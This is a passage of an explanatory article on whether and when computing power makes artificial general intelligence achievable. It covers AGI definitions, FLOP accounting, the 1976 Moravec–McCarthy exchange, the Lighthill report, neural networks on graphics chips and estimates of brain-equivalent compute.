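# What hardware trends show about whether and when AGI can be built

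## Two arguments from computing power: that AGI is possible, and when it will come

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do. People disagree about how far off it is, and even about whether it has already arrived. For about fifty years, some researchers have argued from the growth of computing power that people can build AGI, and some have also used that growth to infer when it will arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec provided a basis for both arguments in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He estimated that the computers of his day were a million times less powerful than an intelligent nervous system, blamed that shortfall for the field's disappointing progress, and thought electronics could close the gap in a decade. The two arguments need different premises, so a person can accept one without accepting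 the other.

Part of the difficulty is that "AGI" has no single definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, treats it as a family of related concepts and settles on systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes definitions of this kind for that omission, arguing that a system that cannot walk across a room is hardly general. Physical work is best treated as an additional requirement that some forecasts include and others don't.

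The choice of definition began to matter in practice in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, also distinguishes breadth from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The arguments from computing power concern a system that matches humans in both breadth and level of ability.

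### Counting computation

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Engineers also use the word for the speed of a processor or for the chips themselves, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, and this causes a good deal of confusion. The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. A number of FLOP is a total, like litres of water in a tank, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a rate, like litres per second through a pipe. According to *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a machine that runs at one petaFLOP per second (10¹⁵ operations each second) performs 86,400 petaFLOP in a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds. That is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Estimates of the brain's computing power are usually rates and the sizes of training runs are totals, so comparing them requires specifying a length of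 time.

The compute behind the most advanced language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this is growth of about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (10 to the power 0.7 is about 5). The total increase since 2020 is roughly 10,000-fold, or four orders of magnitude.

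Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model. Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates it for ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 that took about 2,500 chip-days to train. Each chip could do at most 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumes the chips averaged 30 percent of that peak, since real training runs fall well short of it because chips spend time waiting for data. Multiplying the chip-days by the seconds in a day, the peak rate and 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

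Inference compute is the computation needed to run a model after training. By Epoch AI's count, the original Transformer, the 2017 network whose design most leading models still follow, needs about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP for each token (a word or a piece of one). A twenty-token sentence therefore takes about six billion FLOP. Training the same network took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a billion times as much. But training happens once and inference happens at every use, so after about a billion such sentences, inference has used as much compute as training. Recent "reasoning" systems shift the balance further toward inference because they write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

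### How a neural network learns, and why it takes so much arithmetic

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, with connections between one layer and the next. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights make up most of the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters. A network that guesses the next word of a passage, for example, receives the passage in its first layer as a list of numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by the weights on its connections, adds up the products and passes the result on, until the last layer produces a guess. The training program compares the guess with the real next word, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. It does this for every word in a large batch of text, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the batch's total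 error, and moves on to the next batch. According to Epoch AI, the 2017 Transformer went through 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens each. The network learns any grammar and facts about the world through these small corrections, because nobody programs them in.

Each single operation is trivial, and the expense lies in the number of them. The forward calculation costs about two FLOP per connection, one to multiply and one to add. The backward one costs about twice that, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, because each layer needs two calculations of similar size: one for its own weights, and one for the error it passes to the layer before. That makes six FLOP per parameter for every token, and a common rule of thumb for language models:

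training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The 2017 Transformer had 213 million parameters and processed about 7.5 billion tokens, counting repeats. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A layer-by-layer count gives a somewhat lower figure, 7 × 10¹⁸, mainly because the rule includes parameters in word look-up tables, which need no arithmetic.

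The rule multiplies two quantities, so a model ten times larger that trains on ten times as much text needs a hundred times the compute. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, a figure that Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* takes from the report it summarizes. That is about seven orders of magnitude more than was used to train the Transformer eight years earlier. The main stage of such a run occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers pay for these runs because models' errors have fallen with scale along fairly regular curves, known as scaling laws.

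### The arguments in premises

The possibility argument goes like this:

1. AI fell short in the past because the hardware was too weak.
2. Human-level intelligence needs some finite amount of compute.
3. Hardware has reached that amount, or will.
4. Given the hardware, researchers can find suitable methods and data.

So people can build AGI.

If computers were far too weak for AGI all along, decades of disappointment were to be expected and are little evidence that AGI is out of reach, as a sceptic might claim. This premise about past failure only removes an objection, so the positive reasons to expect success have to come from the other premises. To support those, Moravec appealed to animals. He argued that nature produced intelligent nervous systems more than once, in vertebrates and separately in the octopus and its relatives, so building one need not be as hard as people assumed.

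Nothing in the argument fixes a number. It requires that some sufficient amount of compute exists, whatever it may be, and the words "or will" could cover next year or the next three centuries. A date takes a different set of premises, which make up the timing argument:

1. Researchers can estimate the amount of compute AGI requires.
2. They can project the growth of available compute.
3. AGI arrives near the point where the two meet.

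So the meeting point gives an approximate date for AGI.

One can estimate when computers will have enough compute by dividing the gap between required and available compute, in orders of magnitude, by the orders of magnitude gained each year. An anniversary survey of AI, *2006* (2007), put the supercomputers of the time at about 1 percent of a human brain's raw power and expected speeds to grow a thousandfold per decade. The gap is then two orders of magnitude and growth is 0.3 a year, so supercomputers would reach the brain's raw power in a little under seven years. This estimate covers only hardware, and the survey then raises the question of whether theory and software will keep up.

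Forecasters made this calculation well before 2007. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, traces the method to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1970 combined an estimate of about 10¹² neurons in the brain with the trend towards smaller components and projected an intelligent machine for 1993, give or take ten years. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected the necessary hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s. His forecast is about hardware, and it gives a date for AGI only if we assume that AGI arrives when the hardware does.

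Some forecasters use hardware trends to date AGI, assuming without saying so that it will arrive once computers are powerful enough. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, call this "Moore's law hence AI", after the steady increase in the number of components on a chip. They divide the work that leads to AI into grind, which is steady effort whose pace people predict fairly well, and insight, which people predict badly. Forecasters who date AGI from hardware treat all of this work as grind. Armstrong and Sotala consider that legitimate only if the forecaster has shown that AGI needs no new insights, and they found this step often missing from the 95 dated predictions they reviewed.

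Both arguments require researchers to find the methods eventually, but the timing argument works only if they find them at about the time the hardware is ready. Better methods also reduce the hardware required, so some later forecasts use "effective compute", which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

### Possible, feasible, likely

"Can we build AGI?" can mean at least three things. AGI is possible in principle if some physical machine running some program would meet the definition, whatever the cost. It is feasible if someone could build and run such a machine at an acceptable cost. It is likely by a given date if, all things considered, it will probably exist by then.

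AGI could be possible but too expensive to be of much use. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimates that even if researchers had already solved every problem of algorithms and data, a human-level AGI might still have cost about $1 million an hour to run on the chips of the day. This estimate uses the brain as a guide to the compute required. The paper estimates that costs would have to fall by five orders of magnitude, to about $10 an hour, before AGI could transform the economy. The probability in its title is for whether transformative AGI will actually arrive by 2043, which is a separate question from whether it is possible.

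Some definitions of AGI include a limit on cost. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* quotes one that requires programs to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and for no more money. The million-dollar machine does not meet that definition, though it could meet the one that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, which does not consider price. Forecast dates also depend on the definition. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines.

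### Necessary and sufficient

An amount of compute is necessary for AGI if no system with less could qualify, and sufficient if having that much would bring AGI about without any further discovery. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, denied that Moravec's figure, a millionfold increase in processing power, was either. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas then current would produce human-level intelligence even with a billionfold increase. He also thought that existing computers could reach that level if people programmed them well enough. Yet he allowed that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase, so hardware can speed the work without being necessary or sufficient for it. Three decades later, in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy still held that the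 computers of the 1970s had been fast enough, but that people did not know how to program them. He wrote that most researchers believed AI needed fundamental new ideas, and that nobody could therefore predict when it would reach the human level.

Knowing when a necessary condition will be met may not tell us when the result will follow. Moravec's favourite comparison was with engine power and flight, but buying a house also illustrates the point. Suppose a couple need a deposit of $60,000. They have $20,000 and save $10,000 a year, so they will have the deposit in four years. They also need a lender, a seller and a house they both like, and having the deposit doesn't guarantee any of these. If the deposit is necessary, four years is the earliest they can move in, and they will move in then only if everything else is ready. If an aunt leaves them a house next spring, the deposit was never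 necessary, and they can move in years earlier than they calculated.

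## Whether past doubts about AGI rested on weak hardware

The possibility argument starts from the historical claim that AI fell short because computers were too weak. That claim is about why programs failed, which is a separate question from why people doubted AGI. A researcher in 1975 could have given up on AGI for reasons unrelated to processor speed, even if slow processors were in fact holding programs back. Writings from the time bear on both questions, and the answers differ.

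### The exchange of May 1976

In the early 1970s, Moravec was a student at Stanford, trying to get a computer to interpret camera images. He and his adviser, John McCarthy, disagreed about what the computer lacked. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that McCarthy held the orthodox view of the day that existing machines were fast enough and the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

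The laboratory's machine was a PDP-10, a mainframe that carried out about a million instructions a second. Moravec compared it with the human nervous system. From the anatomy of the eye and visual cortex, he estimated that people perform the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations a second on an image of a million points. (A typical operation subtracts from each point the average of the points around it, which brings out edges.) The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture. He also made an estimate from the number of neurons. If there are 40 billion and each can switch on or off a thousand times a second, they make 4 × 10¹³ binary changes a second. By a similar measure the PDP-10 managed at most 10⁷, a difference of about four million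 times, which he rounded to a million.

Moravec thought a decade would be enough to close the gap because he expected many processors to do it together. In 1976 a million dollars bought about a thousand small computers, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years, as microprocessors went into stoves and cars, and tenfold in the five years after that. The same million dollars would then buy the equivalent of a million of these machines. Much of his paper is about how to connect and program so many processors.

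The shortage of computing power angered him most for its effect on research. Computers couldn't run the straightforward methods, so people spent their time looking for methods that needed less computing power, with no evidence that any existed. He compared this to designing the ideal airplane from first principles. He thought it would be quicker to get an engine powerful enough to lift a bad airplane and then improve the wings. He also suspected his colleagues of ignoring the shortage, partly because they saw no remedy and partly because they feared AI would look impractical and lose its funding.

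McCarthy's *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* are dated 29 May, seventeen days after Moravec's paper. McCarthy doubted that even a billionfold increase in power would be enough without better ideas. Moravec had also written that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and lacked only the machines to run them. McCarthy called this "simply false" and used Moravec's figures to propose a test.

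The eye takes in about ten images a second, so 10,000 operations a second works out to a thousand per image. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds for each operation, so it could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and that a newer model, the KL-10, would need only 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. Anyone with a brute-force method for human-level vision could therefore demonstrate it on a single photograph overnight.

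Slow hardware alone can't explain why nobody had a program that gave the right answer in 1976, because a slow computer running the right program would still have given it eventually. Limited memory is a partial explanation, since a million-point picture at eight bits a point would nearly have filled the PDP-10's main memory of 9.4 million bits. But disks could hold what didn't fit.

Moravec partly answers the objection with an example from his own work in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), an essay for general readers. His program for steering a vehicle by camera took several minutes to process each frame. He often needed tens of frames to tell whether a change had helped, so each trial took hours. Many of the improvements he had in mind would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100. If the program ran a hundred times slower, a four-hour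 trial would take more than two weeks, leaving time for about twenty trials a year.

McCarthy's test applies to someone who already has the program, but slow machines kept Moravec from finding one. If researchers discover methods by trial and error, weak hardware also leaves them with fewer methods, and an observer who sees only bad programs can't tell whether the original problem was the hardware or the methods. Still, in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) granted that even a powerful enough computer would need the right programs, and that people disagreed about how long those would take to write.

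### Were AI's computers stuck at 1 MIPS?

Moravec himself stated a fact that was awkward for his explanation. He wrote in 1976 that computers had improved tenfold every five years since the early days of AI, yet the results were "embarrassingly sparse". If hardware set the pace, that growth should have produced more.

His later answer was that AI researchers never got the benefit of it. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a chapter of a book on robots, measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and held that individual AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computers became cheaper, but the money available for each one fell just as fast:

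| Period | Cost of a typical AI computer | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10 million | about 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | $1 million | about 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1993 | a few thousand dollars | 10 MIPS |
| 1997 | a few thousand dollars | over 100 MIPS |

Around 1990 the cost of these machines stopped falling, and their speed began to rise instead. Within a few years programs were reading print, recognizing speech and driving vehicles across the country. Chess was the main exception to the long stall before then. Computer companies lent their fastest machines to chess projects for the prestige, and chess programs improved steadily from 1956 to 1997 while most of AI seemed to stand still. Chess therefore offers a rough comparison for how AI might have progressed with faster hardware, though it overstates the benefit because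 the game suits machines that search through many possibilities.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whose computer the 1 MIPS figure described. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the best machine in the field, Moravec needed to find out how fast the best ones had been. Moravec replied that hardly anyone in AI could afford a supercomputer, and that attempts to build cheap special-purpose ones had wasted a lot of effort. In 1992 he got about 40 MIPS of useful work from a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, while his desktop workstation gave him 20.

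Moravec also worked out a simplified version of Hanson's proposal. With a thousand researchers on ordinary machines, enough computing power for human-level AI arrives in year 20. With only ten researchers, and the savings spent on computers, it arrives in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error by then. He was conceding that the number of people trying things can limit progress as much as the speed of their computers.

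The shortage of hardware was also partly a choice. By Moravec's account, the largest scientific computers of the 1970s ran about a hundred times as fast as the PDP-10, and physicists and chemists used them heavily. AI researchers didn't, mainly because of money. But Moravec told Hanson that another reason was McCarthy's conviction, passed on to generations of students, that AI didn't need faster machines.

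Hanson's other, stronger objection was that Moravec's evidence came from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought processor speed would limit them. Those researchers worked instead on problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Progress in fields that people already expected to depend on speed is weak evidence about common sense. Moravec answered that human intelligence needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson asked whether people could gather that knowledge as fast as hardware improved, Moravec acknowledged that bigger systems would need far more experiment and data gathering than anyone had yet attempted. Another commentator, the computer scientist Wlodzislaw Duch, recalled that the "fifth generation" AI project had advertised its machines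 by the number of logical inferences they made per second but had achieved little.

Even in the fields that Moravec chose, more than hardware improved. He cites the success of Sphinx II, a speech recognizer that ran in 1992 on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry. Its word detectors were learned automatically from hundreds of hours of speech recorded by thousands of volunteers. So the 1 MIPS claim explains how AI could stagnate while computers improved, but the recovery of the 1990s can't show that AI had lacked only speed.

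### Turing's estimate

The belief that computers are already fast enough dates from the start of the field. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed an imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person when answering written questions. He thought the problem of building such a machine was "mainly one of programming", and he expected the necessary advances in engineering to come.

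Turing was mostly concerned with storage. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he favoured the lower values. He thought that people use only a small part of it for the higher kinds of thinking, and said he would be surprised if the imitation game took more than 10⁹ digits, about half of what he reckoned the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contains. A store of 10⁷ was already practicable. A quarter of a century later, the standard AI machine, the PDP-10 of 1976, still had only about that much main memory, a hundredth of what Turing was confident would be enough.

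Turing was less worried about speed, and he and Moravec drew opposite conclusions from similar facts. Turing noted that the parts of a computer worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which he considered a comfortable margin. But that compares one part with one cell. A component a thousand times faster than a neuron can do the work of about a thousand neurons by simulating them in turn, and a brain has billions of them working at once. Moravec's millionfold gap appears only in a comparison with the whole brain.

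Turing also estimated that sixty people working for fifty years could write roughly 10⁹ digits of program, based on his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, if they threw nothing away. To save time, he suggested writing a simple program that could learn, like a child's mind, and then educating it. He assumed that this would take about as much work as educating a human child. He did not estimate how much arithmetic the learning would require, and learning turned out to use most of the computing.

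### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Turing and McCarthy were optimists who thought the hardware was adequate. The most influential sceptic of the 1970s, the applied mathematician James Lighthill, had different reasons. The Science Research Council, which funded British university science, asked him for an outsider's view of AI, which he formed in two months. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and several replies. After it appeared, the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

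Lighthill listed limited computer power among the reasons robots of the time dealt only with chessboards and coloured blocks, and he observed that one much-admired program needed a large computer to hold a slow conversation about blocks on a table. But the general cause he named for the field's disappointments was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible combinations multiplies as a problem gets bigger. In theorem proving, he wrote, it quickly cancelled any advantage from more powerful computers.

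Suppose that a program looks for a proof by trying every sequence of steps, and that it has ten options at each step. A proof of 20 steps is then one of 10²⁰ sequences. A computer that tries a million sequences a second needs 10¹⁴ seconds to go through them all, or about three million years. A computer a million times faster needs about three years, which sounds like a triumph. But if the proof has 26 steps, the faster computer needs three million years again. All that the millionfold improvement has achieved is six more steps. In general:

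extra steps = log(speedup) ÷ log(options per step)

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so the same millionfold speedup lets an exhaustive search look almost four half-moves further ahead, or about two moves by each player. In Go, with around 250 legal moves, it adds two or three half-moves. Better methods allow a deeper search by reducing the number of moves to consider. The standard method, alpha-beta pruning, skips lines of play that can't affect the result. At best, it cuts the effective number of moves in chess from 35 to about six, and the speedup then adds nearly eight half-moves.

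McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" in their field ordinarily meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some colleagues had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics. As far as Lighthill could see, programs did well only when people had put in a lot of detailed knowledge about the particular problem, so the intelligence was really the programmers'. McCarthy agreed that programs needed such knowledge, and thought the great unsolved difficulty was finding ways to represent it in a computer. The two men therefore largely agreed on what AI lacked, and neither thought it was computer speed.

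Chess showed that faster computers could sometimes succeed despite the combinatorial explosion. Lighthill reported that the best programs played like good county club players. McCarthy expected that better searching alone wouldn't bring programs to master level, and that they would also need to recognize patterns and "chess ideas". In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching. Moravec credits the rise of chess programs to a handful of good ideas, a stock of evaluated openings and endings, and above all a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences they could explore. The number of possible sequences still grew exponentially with search depth, but looking a few half-moves further ahead was enough to beat every human player.

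In 2007, McCarthy wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough. In the same set of answers, he wrote that chess programs substitute computation for understanding, and that when a program needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its designers have failed to understand the task. He compared contests between chess programs to geneticists racing fruit flies. This is a fair complaint from a scientist who wants to know how intelligence works, but it doesn't help a sceptic about AGI, because AGI is a matter of what a system can do, even if its methods are wasteful. He had a stronger case with Go, where programs were still very bad despite considerable effort. He attributed this to their inability to divide a position into parts and analyze the parts separately.

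### Which doubts hardware could answer

Some past doubts about AGI didn't depend on how fast computers were. Much of Turing's paper replies to people who thought machine intelligence was impossible in principle. Some argued, for example, that no set of rules covers everything a person does, or that the nervous system is continuous and a digital computer isn't. Hubert Dreyfus, John Searle and Roger Penrose later argued, for different reasons, that no amount of computation would give a machine everything a human mind has.

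McCarthy mentions people who say that AI must be impossible because it hasn't reached the human level by now. Weak hardware is a direct answer to this doubt. The historical premise of the possibility argument is useful against this inference from past failure, but against very little else.

Doubts about methods and knowledge rested partly on weak hardware. Faster hardware can make an old idea practical and shorten the trials by which people find new ones, though it can't supply a missing idea. It can also take over work that people expected to do by hand. Lighthill thought that machine learning of spoken words was feasible only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits, and that the money spent on recognizing ordinary speech had been wasted. He described the machines and methods of 1972 accurately enough, but twenty years later Sphinx II could handle several thousand words.

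The sceptics in this literature mainly cite problems with methods and knowledge, and the objections of principle come largely from outside the field. Hardware is a minor theme. Moravec is the one author who put it first, and he was trying to explain AI's past failures, not predict more of them. A few well-known authors can't represent everyone who doubted, and Moravec does report that many people in AI's early days suspected the machines were too small. But by 1976 he was complaining that hardly anyone shared his view. Most doubters gave reasons other than weak computers, so it would be a mistake to think their doubts should have faded as computers improved.

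Whether computers were in fact too weak is another question, and the best evidence on it came much later.

### Neural networks on graphics chips

Neural networks were marginal for most of this history. Lighthill discussed them as models of the brain. In his review of Lighthill, McCarthy thought it implausible that networks of simple cells would learn much without additional organization. In 2007 he still wrote that learning programs could represent only a very limited range of things.

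In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in the annual ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. With five guesses allowed per picture, the Toronto network missed the right category 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The network had 60 million parameters and had learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. It trained for five to six days on two graphics chips of a kind that people bought for video games. These chips contain hundreds of small processors that perform the same arithmetic on many points of an image at once, and a layer of a neural network needs the same sort of arithmetic. Others had already trained networks on graphics chips, but this result convinced the field.

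Few of the main ideas were new. Researchers had popularized the method of correcting weights backwards through the layers in the mid-1980s, and Yann LeCun and his colleagues had used a smaller network of similar design to read handwritten digits in 1989. The Toronto group added some useful techniques and relied on a collection of labelled photographs that hadn't existed a few years earlier. But the training would have taken far too long on the machines that AI researchers used for most of the field's history. Each of the two chips could do at most about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If they averaged 30 percent of that, the training took around 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A 1-MIPS computer would have needed about 14,000 years, even if every instruction performed a floating-point operation.

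McCarthy's overnight test therefore works for a program that somebody has written, which can be run slowly on one picture, but not for a program that has to learn. A learning program must process a million pictures many times over before it is any good, which would take 14,000 years on hardware that slow. Slow hardware thus prevents anyone from finding out that methods of this kind work. Moravec had described a mild case of the same problem with his robot.

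Learning also weakened Hanson's distinction between problems limited by speed and problems limited by knowledge. A neural network learns from examples, so given enough data, a shortage of knowledge becomes a shortage of compute. Moravec had noticed early signs of this in the 1990s. Hand-written programs gave the best results at 1 MIPS, but programs at 100 MIPS had so many parameters that learning adjusted them better than people could. Learning eased the combinatorial explosion in a similar way. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It used neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions, so it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in chess. Faster chips had done little for exhaustive search in Go, but they made it practical to learn a good heuristic.

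Moravec and McCarthy were each partly right in their 1976 exchange. Moravec was right that weak hardware was holding back methods that would work, though mostly not the methods he had in mind. McCarthy was right that the ideas of his day were inadequate. A single leading AI chip from 2022 has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, a billion times the speed of a PDP-10, but nobody has reached human-level intelligence by running 1976 programs on one.

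McCarthy's other claim, that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for anyone who knew how to program them, has no comparable support. Even the 2017 Transformer, which is tiny by present standards, would take about five minutes per token at 1 MIPS, and its parameters would far exceed a PDP-10's memory. A program that needs much less computation and memory might exist, as he believed, but nobody has found one.

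## How much compute a human-level mind needs

The timing argument needs a figure for the compute that AGI requires. Most attempts to find one start with the human brain, because the only human-level minds we know of run on it. Brain-equivalent compute is the estimated FLOP/s needed to perform the tasks a human brain performs. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which uses the brain as a unit for a civilization's total computing power, puts it at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and gives the range in the literature as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. The full range of estimates is much wider, partly because people mean different things by matching a brain.

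One aim is to copy the brain's workings in a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls such a copy an emulation if it produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory. AGI doesn't require emulation, because a system that works in a completely different way can do the same tasks equally well. Training such a system takes additional compute.

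Estimates based on the brain aim to find an amount of compute that is sufficient for a human-level mind, and the minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, compares the problem to working out whether a builder has enough bricks to bridge a river when there is only one existing bridge to study. Counting the bricks in that bridge shows how many are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

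### Moravec's retina

In 1998 Moravec based an estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It is among the best understood parts of the nervous system, and robot-vision programs do some of the same work, so their cost gave him a conversion rate. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, calculates in four steps:

1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each one reports on a patch of the image and signals an edge or a movement there.
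2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, and 100,000 × 1,000 MIPS is 100 million MIPS.

Moravec's later estimate is 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s if we count an instruction as one operation. In 1976 he had estimated a million times the power of a PDP-10, which is only 10¹² instructions a second. The later figure works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec granted that this was probably too little to simulate a neuron, but he had in mind efficient programs that do the combined work of groups of about a thousand neurons.

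Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov. This is consistent with his estimate if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec found that plausible but had no independent measurement of it, so the check adds little support for his estimate.

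Moravec's estimate assumes that robot-vision programs do what the retina does, and that the rest of the brain computes as much per unit of volume. Carlsmith doubts both. The retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. Its volume is only 0.4 cubic centimetres by some disputed measurements, which would make a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres about 4,000 times as large. Scaling by the number of neurons instead gives a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and scaling by the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, gives 100,000 to a million. Depending on the factor used, Moravec's thousand MIPS for the retina implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ instructions a second for the whole brain.

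More recent work on the retina suggests a higher estimate. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the signals that individual cells send down the optic nerve in response to natural images. Carlsmith calculates that two such networks use roughly 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000. Scaled up to the brain, these figures imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The networks have a harder task, since they must reproduce the nerve's actual signals and not just find edges. But their size reflects their designers' choices more than any demonstrated need, and Carlsmith treats them as weak evidence.

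### Counting synapses and spikes

The most common method counts events in the brain. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a fibre to other neurons. When a spike reaches a synapse, it makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith's version of the calculation goes like this:

- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- An average synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive somewhere each second.
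- Each arrival costs between 1 and 100 FLOP. One is enough to add the strength of the connection to the receiving neuron's total, and 100 leaves room for learning and for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades.

Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A program must also work out when each neuron fires. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for a neuron's electrical behaviour, takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. Even this fairly detailed model stays within the range.

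Many older estimates are higher because they assume neurons fire faster. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used 100 spikes a second and estimated about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thinks that rate is far too high because spikes use so much energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

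The most important assumption is that a synapse needs no computation until a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse a thousand times a second, at one FLOP per update, would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for those updates alone.

Carlsmith concludes that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. A philosopher by training, he consulted more than thirty experts, but he warns that those who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. The research group AI Impacts (2015) got a similar result with a different method. It estimated how fast the brain moves information around and assumed that the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as ordinary computers, which gave about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. It had not investigated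 whether brains have a similar ratio.

### The price of detail

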